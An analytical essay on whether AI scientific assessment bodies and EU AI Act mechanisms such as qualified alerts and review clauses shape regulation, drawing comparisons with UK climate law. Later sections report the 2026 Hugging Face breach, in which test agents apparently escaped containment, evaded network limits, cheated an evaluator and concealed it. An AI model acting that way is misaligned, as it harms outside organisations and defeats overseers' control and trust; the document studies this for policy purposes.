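Governments asked for the Safety Report at the Bletchley summit, and each full edition came out shortly before a later summit, the first before Paris in February 2025 and the second before New Delhi in February 2026. The summits are not based on a treaty and cannot bind the governments that attend. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments have none to accept or refuse. A minister could agree that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and still leave a rule about testing unchanged, without having to explain the decision.

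The most practical way for the report's findings to reach rule-makers is through advisers nominated by governments. Such an adviser may work in a ministry and can take a finding to the colleagues who write the rules. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

The UN Panel presents its summary report to governments at the yearly Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, governments and others meet there to discuss cooperation and share best practices. The Dialogue adopts no binding rules, and governments can hear the panel's findings there without saying what they will do about them. The organisers based the proposed themes on topics listed in the resolution, such as gaps in countries' capacity and open-source software, and consulted governments, companies and researchers on them. In *Global Dialogue on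 Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU asked for discussions based on a "credible, independent scientific baseline".

Climate negotiators went further in the Paris Agreement. Every five years, each country must submit a new national plan "informed by" the global stocktake, which draws on the IPCC's reports. The obligation is loose because countries decide what to put in their plans, but each must produce a document that others can compare with the science. Members of the Global Dialogue don't have to produce a comparable document.

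### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert, the EU Panel's formal warning to the AI Office, has a low standard of proof. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's implementing regulation of 2025 fills in the procedure:

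1. Members may decide to prepare an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office.
2. A simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members, must vote to issue it.
3. The alert must give its reasons, describe the facts, and name a contact at the company that provides the model. Members may add anything else they consider relevant, including information they gathered themselves.
4. The panel sends it through a secure channel, through which it can also correct or withdraw it.
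5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures from the company. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office may ask for more information first.
6. If the office acts, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, and three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures. If the office decides against acting, it closes the alert.

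One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations. But the article provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, and a recital cannot override an article. The Commission is therefore obliged only to decide whether to act.

The AI Office also need not explain a decision to close a panel alert about a dangerous model. The regulation does require it to state its reasons when it refuses to help the panel obtain a company's documents, and when it turns down a national authority's request for the panel's support.

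The public might not hear of the warning. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but the regulation does not make clear whether an alert counts as an opinion. Panel members also sign a declaration of confidentiality. Legislators could not ask why the AI Office had closed an alert unless they knew the panel had sent one.

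### The EU Panel's first months

The Commission originally planned a bigger role for alerts. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In July 2025, it planned to rely on the panel's alerts until then (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*), two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

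The Commission then used its new powers without waiting for an alert. In August it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions, some of them from the panel, about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

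On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. So far, the panel has had more effect by helping with an inquiry the AI Office already wanted than by starting one of its own.

The Commission's account of the panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, does not mention any qualified alert, and none has become public. This is only weak evidence that the panel has sent none, because outsiders can see little of the procedure. At the meeting, members planned their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The last four are the risks that the Code of Practice already names. The plan also includes "socio-technical risks", meaning harms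 that depend on how people and institutions use a system. A finding from outside the Act's threat model would fit most easily in this category.

### An invented alert

Suppose criminals in eight EU countries use a small general-purpose model to befriend pensioners by text and talk them out of their savings. The developer trained the model with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Act's threshold, and anyone can download it. Victims have lost €400 million in a year. Panel members collect police reports, 35 of the 60 vote for an alert, and the AI Office receives it the next morning.

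The alert is valid because a concrete risk at EU level is enough, even for a model below the threshold. Suppose also that the AI Office takes it seriously and, within two weeks, demands documents from the developer, which agrees to add safeguards to its next version. The criminals keep the old version or switch to one of a dozen similar models. The panel could prepare an alert for each model, but each alert would need its own facts and contact and another 31 votes, and the criminals could switch models again before the panel voted.

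More importantly, the police reports show that cheap, weak models can do serious harm across the EU, which contradicts the assumption that the most capable models pose the gravest dangers. Members may include this finding in the alert if they think it relevant, but the AI Office decides only what to demand of one company. However many alerts members send, no one is obliged to reconsider the definition of systemic risk.

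The Commission could also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which would bring heavier duties for its developer. The Act requires such a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities, so the developer could object that older models write equally persuasive messages. Better evidence from the panel that weak models are dangerous would strengthen this objection.

The summer's incidents raise a similar problem with the Act's scope. They happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models, and lawyers quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the Act's research exemption excludes testing. Stanciuc reports a counter-argument that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. The panel could warn that a particular OpenAI model is dangerous, but it could not use an alert to make the AI Office answer whether the law should cover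 tests.

Members who doubt the Act's theory can also propose a topic to the AI Office or write an opinion on how it classifies models. If three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties, and the conclusions must be public. Three members are far easier to find than the 31 needed for an alert, and public conclusions are harder to ignore than a closed alert, but the Commission does not have to respond to them either.

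### The review clauses

Article 112 sets a separate timetable for revising the Act. A July 2026 law amended the Act, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes that law as simplifying how the rules are implemented. The EU dates and duties in the table come from the pre-amendment text in the European Commission's *Article 112*. The table also shows the yearly review in California's SB 53.

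| Review | When | What it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, lists of AI uses | Every year | Banned practices and high-risk uses | The Commission reports its findings to the Parliament and the Council |
| EU, structure of the lists | By August 2028, then every four years | New areas of high-risk use, transparency duties, supervision | The Commission reports to the Parliament and the Council |
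| EU, whole Act | By August 2029, then every four years | Everything, including the definition of systemic risk | The Commission proposes amendments "where appropriate" |
| SB 53 | By January 2027, then every year | Definitions of frontier models and their developers | A state department makes recommendations to the legislature |

The first review that must cover the definition of systemic risk is nearly three years away. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, AI will be able to complete tasks 24 to 256 times longer in August 2029 than in December 2026. The Commission may propose amendments earlier, and must do so "if necessary", but it decides whether they are necessary.

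In its reviews, the Commission must take into account the findings of the AI Board, the Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring it to consider the Safety Report or the UN Panel's findings. The first yearly review shows how little this obliges the Commission to do. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) came out on 20 May, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. It does not mention the Safety Report, whose second edition had appeared in February, or the EU Panel, which did not exist until June.

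The Commission consulted member states, analysed 547 responses to a public consultation and went through 3,791 incidents in a database that the OECD compiles mostly from news reports. The incidents dated from January 2024 to May 2025, so the newest were almost a year old. Nearly half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and the Commission examined about 30% in detail. It left out hypothetical incidents and kept those in which harm had occurred or had been reasonably likely. This is a sound way to find harms that journalists have already noticed, but it would miss dangers that scientists expect and that have not yet hurt anyone. An assessment body could add most by identifying those dangers.

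The Commission found one potential gap, in the treatment of AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. Seven weeks later lawmakers adopted a ban on such systems in an amending law they were already negotiating when the review came out.

The Commission did not recommend any change for chatbots that offer therapy. One member state and several respondents had raised them, and the Commission conceded that most did not fit any use on the high-risk list. It chose to monitor them and collect more evidence. Even with that evidence, it could add uses to the list by itself only within the eight areas that lawmakers have fixed. In November the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, discussed taking up AI companions as a subject, according to Uuk.

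The Act's firmest requirement to keep up with science is that the Commission "shall" amend the training threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *EU AI Act AI Office responsibilities infographic* (2024) lists this power among the AI Office's tasks. The requirement is hard to enforce because it has no deadline. By contrast, EU law required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had acted unlawfully. The court could enforce the deadline without deciding what the criteria should be, and the Commission adopted criteria in 2017.

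SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider the scientific literature and hear from academics, among others, so it can take the AI assessment bodies' findings into account. If a federal law or regulation defines the same terms, the department must follow that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow, which could give the federal government more influence over the recommendations than scientists have. The legislature does not have to vote on the recommendations or reply to them.

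### The duty to respond in the UK Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 created an independent expert body, the Climate Change Committee, and requires the government to respond to its reports. The Act also committed the government to an emissions target for 2050 and to legal limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, for each five-year period. The Committee reports to Parliament by 30 June each year on progress towards the target and budgets, and by 15 October the government must present Parliament with a response to the points the Committee raised.

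Ministers must take a position in their reply. If they reject a recommendation, they do so publicly, and the Committee can raise it again the next summer with another year of data. Each year, members of Parliament and journalists can compare the reply with the Committee's report. If the AI Office closes an alert without a public response, it faces no such scrutiny.

Ministers have to reply to the Committee, but they do not have to follow its advice. In June 2023 the Committee reported that it was markedly less confident than a year earlier that Britain would meet its targets from 2030. In September the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed the end of sales of new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035. In January 2025 the government backed a third runway at Heathrow, although the Committee had advised against expanding airports without a national plan for managing their capacity. In July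 2024, after 15 years of annual reports and replies, the Committee found that credible plans covered only a third of the cuts needed to meet the 2030 target.

Court rulings have put more pressure on the government than its duty to reply has. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's climate plans were unlawful, in cases brought by Friends of the Earth and other campaigners. The judges relied on other sections of the Act, which require ministers to prepare policies that will enable the country to meet its carbon budgets and to report on them to Parliament. Courts can enforce these duties because the budgets set numerical limits that a plan can fail to meet.

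The yearly exchange is also mostly about whether Britain is on course to meet its limits, and a government can answer all the Committee's points without reconsidering what the limits count. Two other parts of the Act deal with that. One allows ministers to change the 2050 target when climate science or international policy has developed significantly. They must ask the Committee first and publish their reasons if they depart from its advice. Ministers used this power to set the net-zero target, after asking for the Committee's advice in October 2018.

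The other concerned international flights and shipping, which the Act originally left out of the carbon budgets. Its drafters knew this was a gap and required the government either to include these emissions by the end of 2012 or to explain to Parliament why it had not. The Committee recommended inclusion in spring 2012. The government chose to explain and put off the decision. The Committee kept recommending inclusion, and in 2021 the government agreed to count the emissions from the budget that begins in 2033. The clause took a long time to work, but it required the government to address a definition, which neither Article 90 nor the annual progress reports do.

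### Whether to copy it for AI

Requiring the AI Office to reply to the EU Panel's alerts would take little extra work. The office must already evaluate every alert, and it already gives reasons when it refuses to request documents, so it could also write down why it closed an alert. A published reply would also show whether the AI Office disputed the panel's facts or accepted them and weighed the harm differently. In the invented fraud case, the AI Office might answer that police forces and banks are better placed than AI regulators to protect pensioners. That could be right, and Parliament could then ask whether the police and the banks agreed.

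The duty to respond would have to fall on someone who can change what the experts criticise. The AI Office applies the definition of systemic risk but cannot rewrite it. The Commission can propose a new definition, and the European Parliament and the Council decide whether to adopt it. If the AI Office alone had to reply, it could truthfully answer that it had no power to change the definition. Britain avoids this problem because the minister who replies belongs to a government that can bring a bill to the UK Parliament.

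The climate duty may be hard to transfer to AI because AI regulators have no agreed unit of harm and no limit to exceed. Britain's Climate Change Committee compares emissions with a legal limit, both in tonnes, so a minister who replies that policy is working can be shown to be wrong. If the UN Panel warned that a gap in safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", a regulator could reply that it was monitoring the situation, and a year later neither statement could be proved wrong. A duty to reply would therefore give assessors a reason to make specific findings, such as the share of reported frauds that involved models below the training threshold.

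Replies also take time from the people who know most. Suppose the three AI bodies made 60 findings a year that concerned the Act, and a proper answer to each took ten working days. The AI Office would spend 600 working days a year on replies, the full-time work of nearly three specialists who could otherwise be evaluating models. Officials under that pressure would probably start replying with standard paragraphs. Limiting the duty to alerts, and to opinions that a majority of the EU Panel had voted to address to the Commission, would keep the number of replies small.

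A further objection is that a legal duty to respond would attract political attention. Governments left the UN Panel's text alone partly because it doesn't oblige them to do anything. If they had to respond to its findings, they might demand line-by-line approval, as they do for the IPCC's summaries, or fight harder over who sits on the panel. This is a strong reason not to seek such a duty at the UN, where the United States voted against the panel's appointment and could not be compelled to respond anyway. The objection matters less for the EU Panel, because the Commission already chooses its members and no government approves their alerts.

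The British timetable allows three and a half months between report and reply, which would be slow for AI, but legislators could shorten it. In the United States, the transportation secretary has 90 days to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and must give reasons for refusing one. An AI regulator could reasonably have less time to answer an alert about a model already in use and more time to answer a criticism of a definition.

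Lawmakers can also repeal a duty. Nearly all Conservative MPs who voted on the Climate Change Act in 2008 supported it, but in October 2025 their party promised to repeal it. The EU's duties are harder to add or remove, because the Parliament and the Council must both agree.

The clause on flights and shipping is a better pattern for correcting a mistaken threat model than the yearly reply. EU lawmakers could name a doubtful part of the Act, such as the rule that systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They could ask the EU Panel for advice on it by a fixed date, and require the Commission to propose a change or explain to the Parliament why it had not. A court could enforce the date, as one did for hormone-disrupting chemicals, and leave legislators to decide whether and how to change the rule. The clause would still cover only the doubts that lawmakers had when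 they wrote it.

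## What has moved AI regulators so far: reports, incidents or politics

No law yet requires an AI regulator to respond substantively to an assessment body, so the fifth premise depends on what regulators have done voluntarily. That record is short and hard to interpret. Officials rarely explain why they changed a rule, and a report, an accident and an election can all happen within a few months of each other.

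Researchers can look for experts' influence on a rule by checking whether the rule or its official explanation cites the experts' finding, whether the finding came before the decision, and whether the rule resembles the finding more than what others were already asking for. They can also ask what would probably have happened without the experts. Citations are the easiest evidence to check but also the easiest to misread. The policy scholar Carol Weiss argued in 1979 that research often influences officials by gradually changing how they see a problem, which leaves no citation. She also noted that officials use research to support positions they already hold, which can produce many citations.

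Suppose allergy doctors tell ten schools in a report that allergic reactions start in canteen kitchens, and a child at each school then falls ill after lunch. Eight heads would have inspected the kitchen because of the illness alone. With the report, nine do, and all nine cite it. If we counted citations, we would attribute nine inspections to the report, although it caused only one. The order of events does not separate the report's effect from the illness's, because the report came first at every school. But if the heads also threw out a brand of sauce that only the doctors had suspected, the report's influence would be hard to deny.

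### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems by their intended use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It had no separate rules for models that people could use for almost anything. Lawmakers added such rules over the next two and a half years, before any of the AI assessment bodies had reported. The interim Safety Report came out on 17 May 2024, four days before EU governments gave the Act final approval.

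OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the usual explanation, accounts for only part of the change. Slovenia, then chairing the governments' negotiations, had added general-purpose AI to a draft in November 2021, mainly to exempt it. France's draft in spring 2022 proposed duties instead. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, governments agreed a position that left most of the details for the Commission to settle later.

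After the release, the subject became central to the negotiations. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Bengio, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament replied publicly, disagreeing with some of the letter's more alarmist statements but promising rules tailored to such models. The Parliament voted for some in June. The campaigners received a reasoned reply within about four weeks, which the EU Panel cannot require of the AI Office.

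National interests then shaped the result. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The December 2023 deal kept the duties but reserved the heaviest for models with systemic risk, identified mainly by training computation. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably have contained something like the governments' limited text of December 2022. Scientists took part as advisers, signatories and lobbyists, but no international panel existed to advise on whether training computation was a good indicator of danger.

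### The Code of Practice and California's expert report

The risks named in the Code of Practice have an older source than the Safety Report. Experts drafted the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025 and could have drawn on the report's first full edition, which appeared in the middle of that period. But a recital of the Act had already listed dangers identified by "international approaches", including problems of control, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offensive cyber capabilities. Three of the Code's four named risks are on that list, much of which resembles a code of conduct that the G7 countries published in October 2023.

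The Code moved away from the Safety Report in one respect after January 2025. The Code's first draft, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, and the January edition of the Safety Report covered bias. But by the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved discrimination to the list of risks that developers need only consider.

The clearer link is Bengio himself, who chaired one of the Code's working groups. In *EU CoP's Security Focus*, he argued for stronger security requirements, saying that the models to protect are those of the next one to three years. An expert who helps draft a text can press such a point line by line, but readers of the final version cannot tell which contributions were that expert's.

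California's case is easier to trace. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and asked a group of academics for advice. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It cites the Safety Report for, among other things, its division of AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs and privacy). Rishi Bommasani helped write both reports.

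The California group's influence on SB 53 is well documented. The law's findings name the group and commend its principles. In July 2025, within a month of the group's report, Senator Scott Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, both of which the group had recommended, to a bill that had mainly protected whistleblowers. Newsom's decisions offer a rough comparison, since he vetoed the bill that reached him before the report and signed the one that came after. However, he had commissioned the advice and may have wanted a law he could sign.

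SB 53 based its definition of catastrophic risk on SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, but changed the figures. SB 1047 was aimed at mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, caused through weapons, cyberattacks or models acting with little supervision. SB 53's definition does not include the systemic risks that the academics had borrowed from the Safety Report. In Hall's terms, the experts helped to change the instrument but not the threat model.

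### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

Governments have shifted the focus of the AI summits away from safety, the subject of the Safety Report. The 2023 meeting at Bletchley was called the AI Safety Summit, the February 2025 meeting in Paris was the AI Action Summit, and the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi was the AI Impact Summit. The report's first full edition appeared in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. At that summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Three days after the summit closed, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

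The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) names the AI Safety Institute as host of its secretariat, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names the same body under its new name, the AI Security Institute. The report kept its subject and the word "safety" in its title, but publishing it was not enough to hold governments to that subject in the weeks around the Paris summit. The American election of November 2024 and competition over AI investment explain governments' new vocabulary better than any change in the evidence.

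Governments may also have influenced the scientific assessments. When Britain renamed the institute, it announced that the staff would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A year later the Safety Report dropped bias too. The timing and content of the cut are consistent with British influence, but also with the other reasons Bengio and colleagues gave, and there is no evidence that British officials asked for it.

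In New Delhi, ministers and scientists discussed the 2026 edition in a session recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said that policymakers had to turn safety findings into workable guardrails. She cited a law Singapore introduced in 2025 that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images when notified. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, called for more political will. She and Bengio also saw a missing layer between evidence and legislation. Bengio suggested that scientists could set out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing among them.

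When asked what had changed most since 2025, Bengio named AI agents, which work for hours or days with passwords, internet access and less human oversight. The agents that would support his point were tested a few months later.

### What governments said in Geneva

The UN Panel presented its July report on the first morning of the Global Dialogue. The programme in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* allotted an hour for the presentation and comments from governments and others. Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, said in a UN interview that "the question is, will its Member States move?", as reproduced in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026).

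The EU gave the panel its warmest recorded reception. According to the EEAS text, Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, told the meeting that the preliminary findings had already made an important contribution and that political debate about AI was outpacing the evidence. He did not name a particular finding or promise any change to EU rules. He also said that only "rigorous, peer-reviewed, independent, internationally validated evidence" gives policy a solid basis. A regulator who took that literally could set aside any brief that a panel wrote quickly.

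Ministers from Germany, Chad, Thailand, Indonesia, Chile, the Maldives and Rwanda spoke just before or after Viola, and none of them mentioned the report, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second afternoon. Germany had helped to pay for the panel, and its minister did align himself with the EU statement. The ministers talked mostly about access to the technology, skills and national plans. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance".

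Written statements show a similar pattern. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared them and found one recurring theme, universal access to AI and the ability to govern it. The statements included very little about where governments might address AI as a risk to peace or security. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two areas of convergence in the co-chairs' summary are AI's promise for development and the divides in infrastructure and skills. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* also lists human rights and the protection of children among the recurring themes.

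The panel had also written about access and dependence, so some of its findings match what governments said. But developing countries had pressed the same points a year earlier while negotiating the panel's terms, and China had asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, so governments were mostly repeating themselves. The speeches and statements contained much less about the danger that Le Poidevin put at the top of her Reuters story, that nobody can guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

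### The breach at Hugging Face and the panel's brief

Days after the Geneva meeting, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got into Hugging Face's systems. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said publicly that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data.

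The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. It reports that between May and July agents in OpenAI's training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

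The panel gave two interpretations of these events. The one it called the default was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards in general were not keeping pace with capabilities. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel added that a failure at one company can harm others abroad, and that any one firm or government sees too few incidents to recognise every pattern.

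The brief has clear limits. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one, though it also refused to treat that uncertainty as reassuring. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but made no recommendations. Its central finding, that stopping this incident does not show humans will keep control of more capable agents, is also very hard to refute, because it would still be true if a company stopped a hundred incidents.

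Four days after the brief was published, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. The accusation does not affect METR's evidence or the companies' own disclosures, but it gives anyone who dislikes the brief a reason to ignore it.

### Before and after 21 September

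| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By March | The Commission has hired outside specialists on loss of control |
| 11–13 July | Agents breach Hugging Face |
| Late August | The Commission makes its first demands for information under the AI Act |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says it can restrict or recall models |
| 16 September | Commission president Ursula von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier models |
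| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief |
| 29 September | White House accord |
| 9 October | The EU Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | The press reports demands to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 9 November | Paris Call |
| 23 November | Guterres calls for a global framework |

Most of the movement in Brussels came before the brief. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the breach under the AI Act, so the Commission heard about it through an existing legal channel. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier telling companies to "get their house in order", and notes that it was new for the Commission to talk publicly about recalls in connection with particular incidents. Von der Leyen's appeal, reported in Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026),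 came five days before the brief.

According to Constantin, the AI Office sent its demands to the two companies in October because it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. The European Commission's accounts of the EU Panel's special meeting and its November meeting do not mention the UN brief. Bengio sits on both panels and could have passed on the brief's argument, but the Commission also had access to METR, one of the brief's main sources. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that officials had quietly hired METR, among others, to help them spot signs of models evading human oversight. Without a UN Panel, the Commission would probably have learned much the same from METR.

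The other three measures each have a likelier origin than the brief, so even a footnote citing it would be weak evidence of influence. The White House accord, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary commitments signed with President Trump, came eight days after the brief, but the US government had voted against appointing the panel. The Paris Call fits the brief better. The Next Web reported that its signatories, six countries and ten companies, promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which would help with the problem the panel raised, that nobody sees enough of them. But California had required incident reports since January, and aviation has shared them for decades.

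António Guterres, who had proposed the panel's members, was the most likely of the four to listen to it. On 23 November he asked countries to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. He had already called for a global governance mechanism at the opening in Geneva, days before the breach (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026).

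### Do incidents change minds, or do assessments?

On this evidence, incidents look like the stronger influence. Scientists had warned of the problem well before the July breach. Bengio had singled out agents in February, and a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, published by the United Nations University, had warned that tools for detecting deception by AI were falling behind. Those warnings did not lead to public talk of recalls, but there was some two months after the breach. An expert named Saxe told Scientific American that people would look back on the breach as an "inflection point" because real damage was now possible.

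Defenders of assessment can reply that incidents need interpretation, and that the same facts can support different readings. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, reads the breach as a systems problem more than an alignment problem, the kind an accident investigator would write up drily. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats it as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. An official who agrees with Haldar will ask for better-sealed test environments and may never ask how companies train their agents, which an official who accepts the other reading will want to know.

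The reply is right about logic, but the Commission seems to have chosen its reading without the panel's help. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, opened the special meeting of the EU Panel and, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), said that the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. She may have meant only that the Commission had enough powers. Still, the UN Panel had found that the governance challenge was moving from models to agents, and Virkkunen, who is in charge of a law built around models, called the rules adequate before her own experts had finished their first discussion. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubt about whether the law covers a model that escapes during testing.

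Assessment may matter more before an incident than after it. The Code of Practice had named loss of control as a risk in 2025, so when the breach came, the Commission had a category for it and a duty it could enforce. Without the category, the police might have handled the breach as an ordinary computer crime. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had also prepared by running exercises on a loss-of-control emergency in 2025 and drawing up warning levels from 0 to 5. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the breach as a documented indication on that scale. However, the Commission's category came from the G7, the Act's recital and the Code's drafters, and the Safety Report contributed to it at most in part, through Bengio.

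Categories written in advance also determine which events officials notice. The breach was sudden, had a date and a named victim, and fitted a risk already on the list. A chatbot that slowly worsens thousands of users' depression causes no such event, and in its May review the Commission had left therapy chatbots for further monitoring. If regulators move mainly when an incident fits an existing category, they will keep improving their defences against the dangers they already expected. An assessment body could help most with the dangers they did not expect, but there is no example on record so far of such a body's work changing an AI rule on one of these.

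The AI Office could test the two readings of the July breach with its present powers. If poor security was the whole problem, agents in properly sealed environments should seldom try to get out. If training gives them goals of their own, they will keep trying and fail more often. The Commission's October questions about breaches of containment cover successful escapes, but the AI Office would also need the number of blocked attempts, before and after the companies improved their security, and the number of test runs in which those attempts occurred.
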